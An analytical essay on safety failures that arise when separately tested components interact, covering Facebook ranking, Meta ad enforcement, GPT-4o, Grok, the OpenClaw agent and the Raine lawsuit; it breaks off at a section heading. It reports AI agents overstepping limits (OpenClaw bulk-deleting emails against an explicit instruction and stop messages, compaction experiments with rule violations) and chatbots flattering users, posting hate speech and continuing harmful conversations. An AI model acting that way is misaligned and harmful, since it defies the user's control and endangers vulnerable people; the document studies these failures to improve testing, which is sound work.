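An internal report from October 2019 warned that even a demotion of 90 percent could not offset the promotion of posts that the ranking had amplified hundreds of times, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. The table applies both demotions to three posts, assuming that the middle one started at 300 and the ranker amplified it 300 times.

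| Post | Score before demotion | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | 150 | 30 |
| Amplified 300 times | 90,000 | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Extreme outlier | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

A demoted post still scores higher than an average one if its boost times the remaining share of its score is greater than 1. A 50 percent cut cancels a boost of 2, a 90 percent cut cancels a boost of 10, and a boost of 300 would require a cut of 99.7 percent. The ranker set the boost and another team set the cut, so that team could not know whether its demotion was strong enough without looking at the ranker's output.

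A limit on scores would have been simpler. If no post could score above 500, halving would bring even the most popular one down to 250, below the average. Without a limit, boosts could become very large. To encourage people to stream, for example, Facebook let the live video weight multiply a post's score by up to 600, which led to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several poor-quality videos, according to one internal document. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, the company capped the weight at 60. A post that received the full 60-times boost and then a 90 percent demotion would still have six times its unboosted score.

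This is an interaction between parts that passed their own tests. The classifier could be right about a post and the demotion could cut its score by exactly half, and a test on ordinary posts would show both working. The failure appeared only for posts with very high scores, which are also the ones many people are likely to see. The ranker could put the most engaging posts first without a limit on scores, and needed one only because someone else was halving them. On Ladkin's view of system boundaries, it would be just as legitimate to call the missing limit a defect in the ranker.

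How much harm got through is unknown. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," but that comment doesn't measure the harm. Only a few posts had the most extreme scores, and Merrill and Oremus don't report how many views those posts received or whether Facebook later capped scores in general. The October 2019 report expressed concern that the feed was "becoming an arms race" because different teams wrote code that worked at cross purposes.

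### When demotions stopped working

A later failure looks similar from outside but has a different cause. In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The feed was distributing posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods, instead of demoting them, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided, then returned several times until they fixed the problem on March 11, 2022, according to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022).

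The internal report estimated that the failure had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible "integrity risks." Demotions may not have worked properly in those views, but the estimate does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful. Demotions of probable nudity, violence and Russian state media also failed. Osborne, by then speaking for Meta, confirmed five episodes of inconsistent demotion and attributed them to a software bug. He said they coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics and had no meaningful long-term effect. The bug did not affect the deletion of posts that clearly broke the rules.

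On the published facts, this was a weakness of the safety layer alone, not a conflict between components, because the demotion did not work as intended. But according to the internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 and had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Something presumably changed that month, and if it was an update to another component, the case would be partly an interaction between components.

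The bug also gives a rare hint of how much demotions reduce views. If views rose 30 percent when the demotion failed completely, the demotion had been removing about 23 percent of the views those accounts would otherwise have had (1 − 1/1.3). If it failed only in part, its normal effect was larger. A platform that publishes only how much it lowers a post's score reveals little about how well it protects users, because the score doesn't measure how many people see the post.

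### Pages that recycled viral posts

In May 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread on Facebook after somebody slowed it down to make her seem drunk. A page that shared it had built its audience by reposting material that had already gone viral elsewhere, a tactic Facebook employees called "manufactured virality." According to Time, pages that used this tactic received 19 percent of all views of pages' posts but 64 percent of the views of pages' misinformation. A view of one of their posts was therefore about 7.6 times as likely to be of misinformation as a view of another page's post.

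In April 2020, integrity staff asked Zuckerberg to support a plan to demote these pages. They expected no loss of daily visits or likes, though some researchers thought the plan might reduce MSI, and they said they still had to measure its benefit. After the meeting, they reported that, because of Zuckerberg's feedback, they were "deprioritizing" the work in favor of projects with a clearer effect on integrity. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, denied that anyone had discouraged the research. He said researchers pursued the idea, saw no significant impact in early results and were free to continue.

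This case is harder to classify than the refusal to extend the downstream MSI fix. The recorded reason for the decision is doubt about the benefit, not fear of losing engagement, and Zuckerberg approved other demotions at the same meeting. The staff's presentation also points to a weak safety component, since Facebook already had a policy against such pages but enforced it inconsistently. An interaction between ranking and moderation is plausible too, because a ranker trained on engagement will favor posts that have already gone viral once. Establishing it would require measuring how much reach the pages lost under a ranker that ignored predicted comments and shares.

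### Scam ads and a limit on lost revenue

Ranking also determines which ads people see. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes investigations that Reuters published in November and December 2025, based on internal Meta documents. Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Its systems banned an advertiser only if they calculated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold could keep advertising, but Meta charged them more to win auctions for ad space.

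According to the documents, users who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the personalization system tries to match ads to a user's interests. A hypothetical example shows how this can cancel the effect of the higher price. In a simplified auction, an ad's strength is its bid times the predicted chance of a click. A shoe shop and a suspected scammer both bid $1, but as a penalty, the system counts only half of the scammer's bid. If the predicted chance of a click is 1.5 percent for the shoe ad and 2 percent for the scam ad, the shoe ad wins by 1.5 cents to 1 cent. If the user then clicks on a scam ad and personalization raises the scam ad's predicted chance to 4 percent, its strength doubles to 2 cents and it wins despite the penalty.

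The penalty may still work well on average. Stone said that testing found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue after Meta introduced it. But in this example it fails for a user who has just shown that scams appeal to them. That failure is consistent with a bad interaction between sound components, since personalization follows the user's interests and the fraud classifier may be correct about the advertiser.

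A protection for large Chinese ad agencies caused a similar conflict. When automated systems flagged an ad from one of these agencies, Meta left it running until a human had reviewed it, to prevent mistaken removals. If reviewers were busy, the review could take days or never happen. The added time was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives," according to one internal document.

In a February 2025 document, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or about $135 million for the first half of 2025. That limit included revenue lost from honest advertisers blocked by mistake as well as from scammers. Meta estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk alone brought in $3.5 billion every six months, about 26 times the limit.

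If the limit was binding, Meta knowingly accepted weaker enforcement against prohibited ads rather than lose more than a set share of revenue. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. One of Meta's targets gives his account some support. The company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and other prohibited ads from an estimated 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025. That would be difficult under a strict cap of 0.15 percent unless other ads replaced most of the lost income. Stone also called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive." Yet the manager in charge wrote to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," so at least one team seems to have treated the number as a rule.

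Events in China suggest that the safety layer could have done more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19 to 9 percent of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then asked the team to pause and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. The motive for stopping is still in dispute. An internal document linked the pause to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck." Stone said that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its end, and that he had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had done.

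### Teenagers' feeds and the trials of 2026

In another internal study, Meta surveyed 1,149 teens during the 2023–2024 school year, then sampled by hand what they saw on Instagram over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5 percent of the content concerned body shape, judgments of bodies or disordered eating, compared with 3.3 percent for the others, according to Reuters' *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

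Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5 percent of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, because they were built to catch rule violations and this content broke no rules. That is consistent with a safety component that was weak by itself because it had never covered these cases. Recommendations may have made the problem worse by showing teenagers more of whatever held their attention. But the researchers stressed that they could not establish causation, since unhappy teenagers may seek out such posts. A test that turned off personalization for some teenagers would help separate the two explanations. Stone said the study showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that the company had since halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw.

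Lawsuits brought out more records in 2026, including some about systems other than the feed. At a trial in New Mexico, a witness named Levine discussed an internal document about friend recommendations. According to MLex, the document indicated that these recommendations had helped foster relationships between adults known for inappropriate interactions with children. If Meta knew about these accounts and the recommender did not use that information, then a warning in one component did not reach another. Confirming this would require the full document and evidence of what information the recommender received.

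Court documents have an advantage over leaks because the other side can question witnesses about them and produce its own documents, but lawyers still select which ones to present. In a closing argument quoted by Fortune (2026), the state's attorney Linda Singer said that Meta's algorithms had recommended sensational and harmful content to teenagers, but this is one party's reading of the evidence.

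The jury also did not have to decide whether ranking had defeated moderation. It found violations of the state's consumer protection law. Its instructions, which appear in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (2026), were to count people under 18 who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if properly informed. Under that test, a company could owe penalties for concealing any of the three causes, whether an interaction between components, a weak classifier or a deliberate trade-off.

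The second phase, before a judge alone, dealt more directly with the product's design. A computer scientist testified that the court should make Meta give safety as much weight as engagement in its recommendation formula for minors (Salvatore, *Meta's Algorithm Needs Revamps, Judge Hears In $3.7B Trial*, 2026). Meta warned that it might withdraw from the state if it had to follow impractical orders, according to AP (2026). The New Mexico Department of Justice puts the final judgment at $942 million, with five years of supervised reform.

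A larger federal trial in Oakland, California, ended before a jury could weigh the evidence. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026, during the trial's second week, to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The proposed terms include daily time limits, fewer notifications and stronger controls on content about bullying, eating disorders and self-harm. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to testify the evening before the states announced the deal. Zuckerberg had also been expected to testify. The evidence of his part in the decisions of 2020 and 2024 comes largely from other people's notes.

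## Company post-mortems: GPT-4o and Grok

OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both published post-mortems in 2025 to explain what went wrong after updates made their chatbots behave badly. A company's staff can examine training data, logs and test scores that outsiders can't. But they also decide what to leave out of a post-mortem, whereas leaks and lawsuits reveal records that the company didn't choose to publish.

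### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT praised everything. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot answered that the idea "has potential," according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged.

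By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The changes that had each looked good alone included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Until then, OpenAI's primary reward signal had held sycophancy in check. The company believes that the changes together weakened that primary signal's influence, much as two harmless signals did in the invented example about fasting. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

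If this is right, two components of training conflicted. The new signal made the model more likely to give answers users liked, as intended, but this weakened the part of training that restrained flattery.

OpenAI was more careful in its claims about memory. It had seen cases in which a user's stored memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. Researchers have since tested in experiments whether it does.

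OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published it four days after starting the rollback. It included no reward weights and no comparison of models trained with one change removed at a time. Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries described a simpler cause, saying that teams examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If that was the cause, testing the feedback change alone might have caught the problem, provided that the test measured sycophancy. But if the harm required several changes together, only a test of the combined model could have caught it.

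The rollback doesn't settle the matter, because it undid all the changes together. It also restored a version, released in late March, that was already somewhat sycophantic, though the April changes made ChatGPT more so. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates, which included that one, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Company leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

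### Why the launch tests looked good

OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update. They kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users in an A/B test. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees.

The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the new reward signal had trained the model to earn good ratings. If the share of rated answers that got a thumbs-up rose from 60 percent with the old version to 66 percent with the new one, for example, the gain could come from better answers or from more flattering ones. The ratings could not distinguish between these causes, even with more users in the test.

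People noticed problems that the metrics did not detect. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy.

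Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test reports. But if the people who approved the launch knew that the team responsible for tone had identified the problem, it looks more like they knowingly traded safety for growth. Neither account suggests that anyone had estimated how often the model would flatter users or how much harm would follow.

OpenAI presented the launch as a deliberate choice. It wrote that it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results from users, that it went with the users, and that "this was the wrong call." A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so this is one of the more credible parts of the post-mortem.

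OpenAI also cannot easily argue that the need for the missing test was unforeseeable. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that work part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let deception, unreliability or problems with personality block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected users to notice little change. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known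 limitations.

### Approval as a reward

Some critics think the mistake was rewarding approval at all, not just choosing a bad weight. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models can learn to exploit the quirks of the people who rate them, and so seem better than they are. On this view, any training that rewards approval will tend to produce flattery, and a new test only limits how much of it reaches users.

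In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't promise to stop rewarding approval. The change should help with flattery that people tire of, though it may not help with flattery they come to depend on. In experiments described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people who had dealt with a sycophantic AI were more convinced that they were right, less inclined to apologize and more likely to say they would use it again. The last finding concerns what people said they would do. HH's users did come back more often, but HH differed from the old version in more than flattery, so flattery may not be the reason.

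OpenAI defends ratings as useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong similarly said that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." Both points are reasonable. As a compromise, OpenAI could use ratings to judge models but never to train them. That alone would not have stopped the April launch, because OpenAI also used ratings to judge HH, and HH did well.

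Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2020, she tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her remark is about the general danger, so it doesn't establish what the people who approved HH knew.

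The pressure to increase use continued after OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default in August 2025. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5 percent by the end of the year.

### Old instructions in Grok

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and X users can get a reply from it by tagging it in a post. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler." In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update the night before to code "upstream" of the bot had unexpectedly added outdated instructions to its intended ones. xAI said the outdated instructions stayed active for 16 hours.

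After experimenting with Grok's instructions, xAI blamed three of them. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging." xAI said that together they led Grok, in certain circumstances, to ignore its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread when it should have refused to join in.

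Tests of the model alone could not have found this, because the model had not changed. A chatbot's answer depends on everything the product gives the model, which here included the bot's instructions, the thread and the user's post. Suppose testers try the approved instructions and the old ones on two threads, one about gardening and one full of antisemitic posts. Grok's replies are acceptable in both threads with the approved instructions, but with the old ones it might sound chatty about gardening and join in the abuse in the other thread. Only one of the four combinations fails, so testers would miss the problem unless they tried the old instructions on the antisemitic thread.

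xAI said that it normally tests a new model first alone and then as part of the bot, with the bot's own system prompt. Even the second test would have missed the problem if it took place before the code changed. The company also said that no other service using its models was affected, which fits a fault in the bot's instructions. After the incident, it ran simulations of the threads that had set Grok off. Running a standing collection of such threads through the complete bot after every code change would have been the natural way to catch the problem earlier.

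This is a borderline case of component conflict. According to xAI, nobody meant those instructions to be active, so their return was an ordinary bug. But once active, they worked as written and overrode the restraint the model had learned in training.

Critics doubt that the bug explains everything. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had openly told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims over the July 4 weekend, days before the incident. If the new instruction contributed, a deliberate policy was part of the cause. After the incident, xAI's published instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims if solid evidence supported them, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the company's explanation "a flimsy excuse."

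The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified," in a comment quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. According to KnowTechie, his reason was that Grok had started some of the hateful exchanges itself. This is a good objection to Musk's claim that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts," and to the idea that it only echoed other people's posts. It is weaker against the claim that the old instructions were responsible, because the instruction about giving offense could have affected Grok's posts in any thread.

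xAI could have answered much of this by showing how Grok replied to the same threads with each of the two changes undone. The company named the lines it held responsible but gave no results.

xAI also had a recent reason to watch the bot's instructions closely. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Somebody had told Grok to give a specific response on the subject, so this was not a conflict between components. But no test of the model alone would have caught this failure either.

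### A safety instruction lost in a long session

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, work on her email. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting emails in bulk anyway. She sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer it was working on and shut it down.

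Willison (2026) quotes her explanation. The instruction had worked well on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, many agents compact a long session as it approaches the limit. They have a model summarize the session so far, discard the original and continue from the summary, so an instruction the summary omits may be lost.

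The story rests on Yue's own posts and a screenshot, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) words it cautiously. Yue was not certain of the cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. The loss of the first instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

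Experiments give better evidence that compaction can cause this kind of failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the inbox task with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act, let each session grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it and sent a neutral message such as "continue." The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards.

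The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The wording of the summaries may partly explain why some deletions remained. In at least one session, the summary left out the instruction and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

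*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks with rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of trials, with rates from 0 to 59 percent depending on the model. Chen had deliberately made the summaries short. Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to one organization. They rose by 6 points for general safety norms that models often follow without a rule, such as refusing to disclose a customer's Social Security number. Compaction is therefore a greater threat to safety instructions added by a company or user than to refusals trained into the model.

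Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 trials for each pairing. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but not when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summarizer causes the failure, not the agent. That is slightly overstated, because Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. But the summarizer is still the larger cause, and a safety test of the agent alone would miss it.

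The usual tests of compaction would not detect it either, because they measure whether the agent can still finish its work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long research and programming tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the scores hardly depended on how early compaction began. But on a programming task with three rules against cheating, the first summary had lost about one rule on average and the tenth had lost almost two, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints.

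In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries produced by compaction lost 6 percent of users' requests for features, but 36 percent of their instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because an agent can tell from its files what it has been building, but not what the user told it to avoid. Compaction is a clear case of component conflict because it drops instructions the safety layer needs while keeping the information needed for the task.

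Lost rules don't explain every violation that follows, however, because the agents that cheated in these experiments had started before the first compaction. Better summarizers may also reduce the loss, since Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.5 of the three rules per compaction while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7.

A product can also store its rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing instructions to a separate list, which they attached to the summary. This preserved more than 90 percent of instructions, whereas the summarizers alone kept 17 percent on average. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the agent always kept.

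### Which test was missing

| Case | Component that changed | Safeguard that lost force | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reward signals, and perhaps memory and training data | The main reward signal, which had restrained sycophancy | A measure of sycophancy that could block the launch |
| Grok | Code that supplied the bot's instructions | Values and refusals trained into the model | Hateful threads run through the full bot after the code change |
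| OpenClaw | Compaction, triggered by a larger inbox | The user's instruction to wait for approval | A session long enough to trigger compaction |

Testing the whole product isn't enough if the test measures the wrong thing, happens at the wrong time or runs at the wrong scale. OpenAI tested the combined model but didn't measure sycophancy. xAI says it tests the complete bot, but the code changed afterwards. Yue ran the complete agent for weeks, but on an inbox that was too small.

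Companies have an interest in having such failures classified as bugs, because a bug suggests that nobody chose the outcome and that deleting some code has ended the danger. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, applies the term "accountability laundering" to companies that say "the algorithm did it." She discussed OpenClaw at an industry congress in March 2026 and called for rigorous testing of agents (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

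OpenAI's account is more convincing than xAI's because OpenAI admits a bad decision as well as a technical cause, and interviews with employees support much of what it says. xAI blames obsolete code and says little about the instructions it had chosen to add that same week. Outsiders can't fully check either account without the companies' models, training data and logs. The OpenClaw case began with the weakest evidence, a user's posts about her own inbox, but researchers could test the suspected cause with an open model and a published compaction prompt.

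## Court filings: chatbots that flagged danger and kept talking

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs say what they believe happened and which laws they think the defendant broke. Everything in it is an allegation unless the defendant admits it or a court finds it true. But complaints about chatbots often quote long private conversations that no company would publish. They also quote the company's own rules and test results, which anyone can check.

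Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Their original *Complaint* accused the company of defective design, negligence and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that Adam started using ChatGPT for homework and that, according to his parents, it became his "confidant and therapist." They allege that one part of the product detected that he was in danger while another kept talking to him.

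### A score with no action attached

According to the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for several kinds of harm. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, including 181 with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family alleges that, despite these flags, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

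The Raines say this tracking happened in real time. But they attribute at least one score to the Moderation API, a tool that OpenAI also offers to outside developers. If their lawyers ran the chats through that tool after Adam's death, the figures are evidence of what the classifier could detect, but not of what the live product recorded. OpenAI's logs could establish whether the tracking happened during the chats.

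A classifier's score protects nobody unless it leads to an action, such as warning the model, showing a hotline, ending the chat or alerting a person. In simple terms:

Share of dangerous chats made safer = share detected × share of detections that lead to an effective action

If a classifier detects 99 percent of dangerous chats but only 5 percent of its detections lead to effective action, about 5 percent of dangerous chats become safer. A classifier that detects only half of them would make 25 percent safer if half of its detections led to effective action. The Raines cite OpenAI documentation that puts the accuracy of self-harm detection at up to 99.8 percent, but that figure doesn't measure how often a detection leads to effective action.

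In 2025 ChatGPT directed users who expressed suicidal intent to crisis hotlines, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. When users threatened other people, OpenAI sent the conversations to a small team of reviewers who could ban accounts, according to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*.

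OpenAI deliberately chose to do less about self-harm flags than about violence flags, though its stated reason was privacy rather than growth. Privacy is some reason not to call the police, since people who expect a police visit may stop telling anyone how they feel. It is a weaker reason for not having a trained person read the chat at all.

The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped Adam's conversations, since ChatGPT already blocks requests for copyrighted text. In each of their examples, the chatbot declines a single request, and in one it also offers to help with something else. The examples are good evidence that ChatGPT could refuse a request, but not that it could end a conversation.

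### One message against months of memory

eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes Maria Raine telling NBC News, "It knows that he's suicidal with a plan, and it doesn't do anything." The "it" she described was several components, each with different information. The classifier scored messages and images one at a time. The model generated the reply using the current conversation and memories stored from earlier ones.

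According to the amended complaint, the classifier scored the last image Adam sent at 0 percent for self-harm risk, although the model's reply indicated that it had interpreted the image correctly. Missing such an image is a weakness of the classifier itself. But even a one-line note about the previous months would have made the image much easier to judge, and the product had the information needed to write one.

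A record of earlier messages can add a lot of information, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a rule acts on any message rated more than 90 percent likely to be harmful, and a user sends 30 messages in a month that are each rated 40 percent. The rule never acts. If the messages were independent, the chance that all 30 were harmless would be 0.6³⁰, or less than one in a million. They are not independent, because someone writing a crime novel could send all 30. But a component that receives the whole month's messages can check for signs of a novel, while one that judges each message separately can't.

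OpenAI turned ChatGPT's memory feature on by default, and Adam left it on. The feature allegedly recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline." His parents say the chatbot tailored its replies to the values and tastes it had stored, and that its humanlike, flattering manner deepened his reliance on it. By March 2025 he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day, and he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

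If the Raines' account is right, memory worked against safety. It made the conversation more personal, as intended, and this helped keep a boy in crisis talking to a chatbot whose safety checks did not make the same use of his history. However, his heavy use may have been more a result of his distress than a cause of it. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's technology could already analyze whole conversations for signs of a crisis. If so, the company had a remedy and did not use it, whether by choice or by oversight. OpenAI could test the role of memory by replaying the same messages with memory off, then with memory on and a safety check that reads it.

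### Looser rules

The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards before Adam died. The plaintiffs' summary, *News Alert* (2025), describes this as a change in legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The summary describes three stages in OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT.

From 2022, OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that." On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI published the first Model Spec. It instructed ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm, and not to encourage or enable self-harm. On February 12, 2025, a new version instructed ChatGPT to "take care in risky situations" and try to prevent imminent harm. According to the summary, suicide was no longer in the category of fully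 disallowed content, but intellectual property violations still were.

These documents are public, so anyone can check the changes. OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. The family says the company wanted more engagement, but it could also have had a safety reason to drop the old rule, because a flat refusal gives a person in distress nobody to talk to and no reason to seek help. According to the family's amended complaint, the 2024 rules told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources. A chatbot can keep listening without giving dangerous information, so the family has to show that the new rules made ChatGPT more likely to keep listening and also give that information.

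One possible mechanism is a conflict between rules. The Raines say the Model Spec required ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. Such a rule is useful when a nurse or novelist asks about suicide, but it can defeat the rule against helping with self-harm when a user's earlier messages have already made the intention clear. The Raines allege that this happened, and that ChatGPT assumed innocent intent with each new exchange despite what it had stored.

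In their summary, the plaintiffs also link the February change to a rise in Adam's use. They count a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6 percent of which contained self-harm language, and 300 a day in April, 17 percent of which did. The timing fits the allegation, but it would also fit a worsening illness. In addition, a new rulebook affects a chatbot only once the company trains or instructs a model to follow it.

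These counts are hard to reconcile with the number of flags. Seventeen percent of 300 is about 50 a day, but the amended complaint reports just over 20 flagged messages a week. Either the two documents count different things, or the classifier did not flag most of the messages that contained self-harm language.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI knowingly traded safety testing of GPT-4o for an earlier launch. They say Altman moved the launch up to beat a Google event by a day, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests to one week. They quote OpenAI's preparedness team as calling the process "squeezed." That team evaluates catastrophic risks, so its remark supports the claim that testing was rushed but is little evidence of how OpenAI tested for self-harm.

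In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts dating back several years before he used it. OpenAI has also said the lawsuit quotes "selective portions" of his chats, according to PolitiFact.

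Adam's history of suicidal thoughts is relevant to what caused his death, which is a separate question from whether the safety layer worked. The 100 referrals can support either side. They show that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger, but also that it had signs of danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. The family counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam, but this count is similarly ambiguous because it does not separate harmful replies from those that urged him to get help.

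### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

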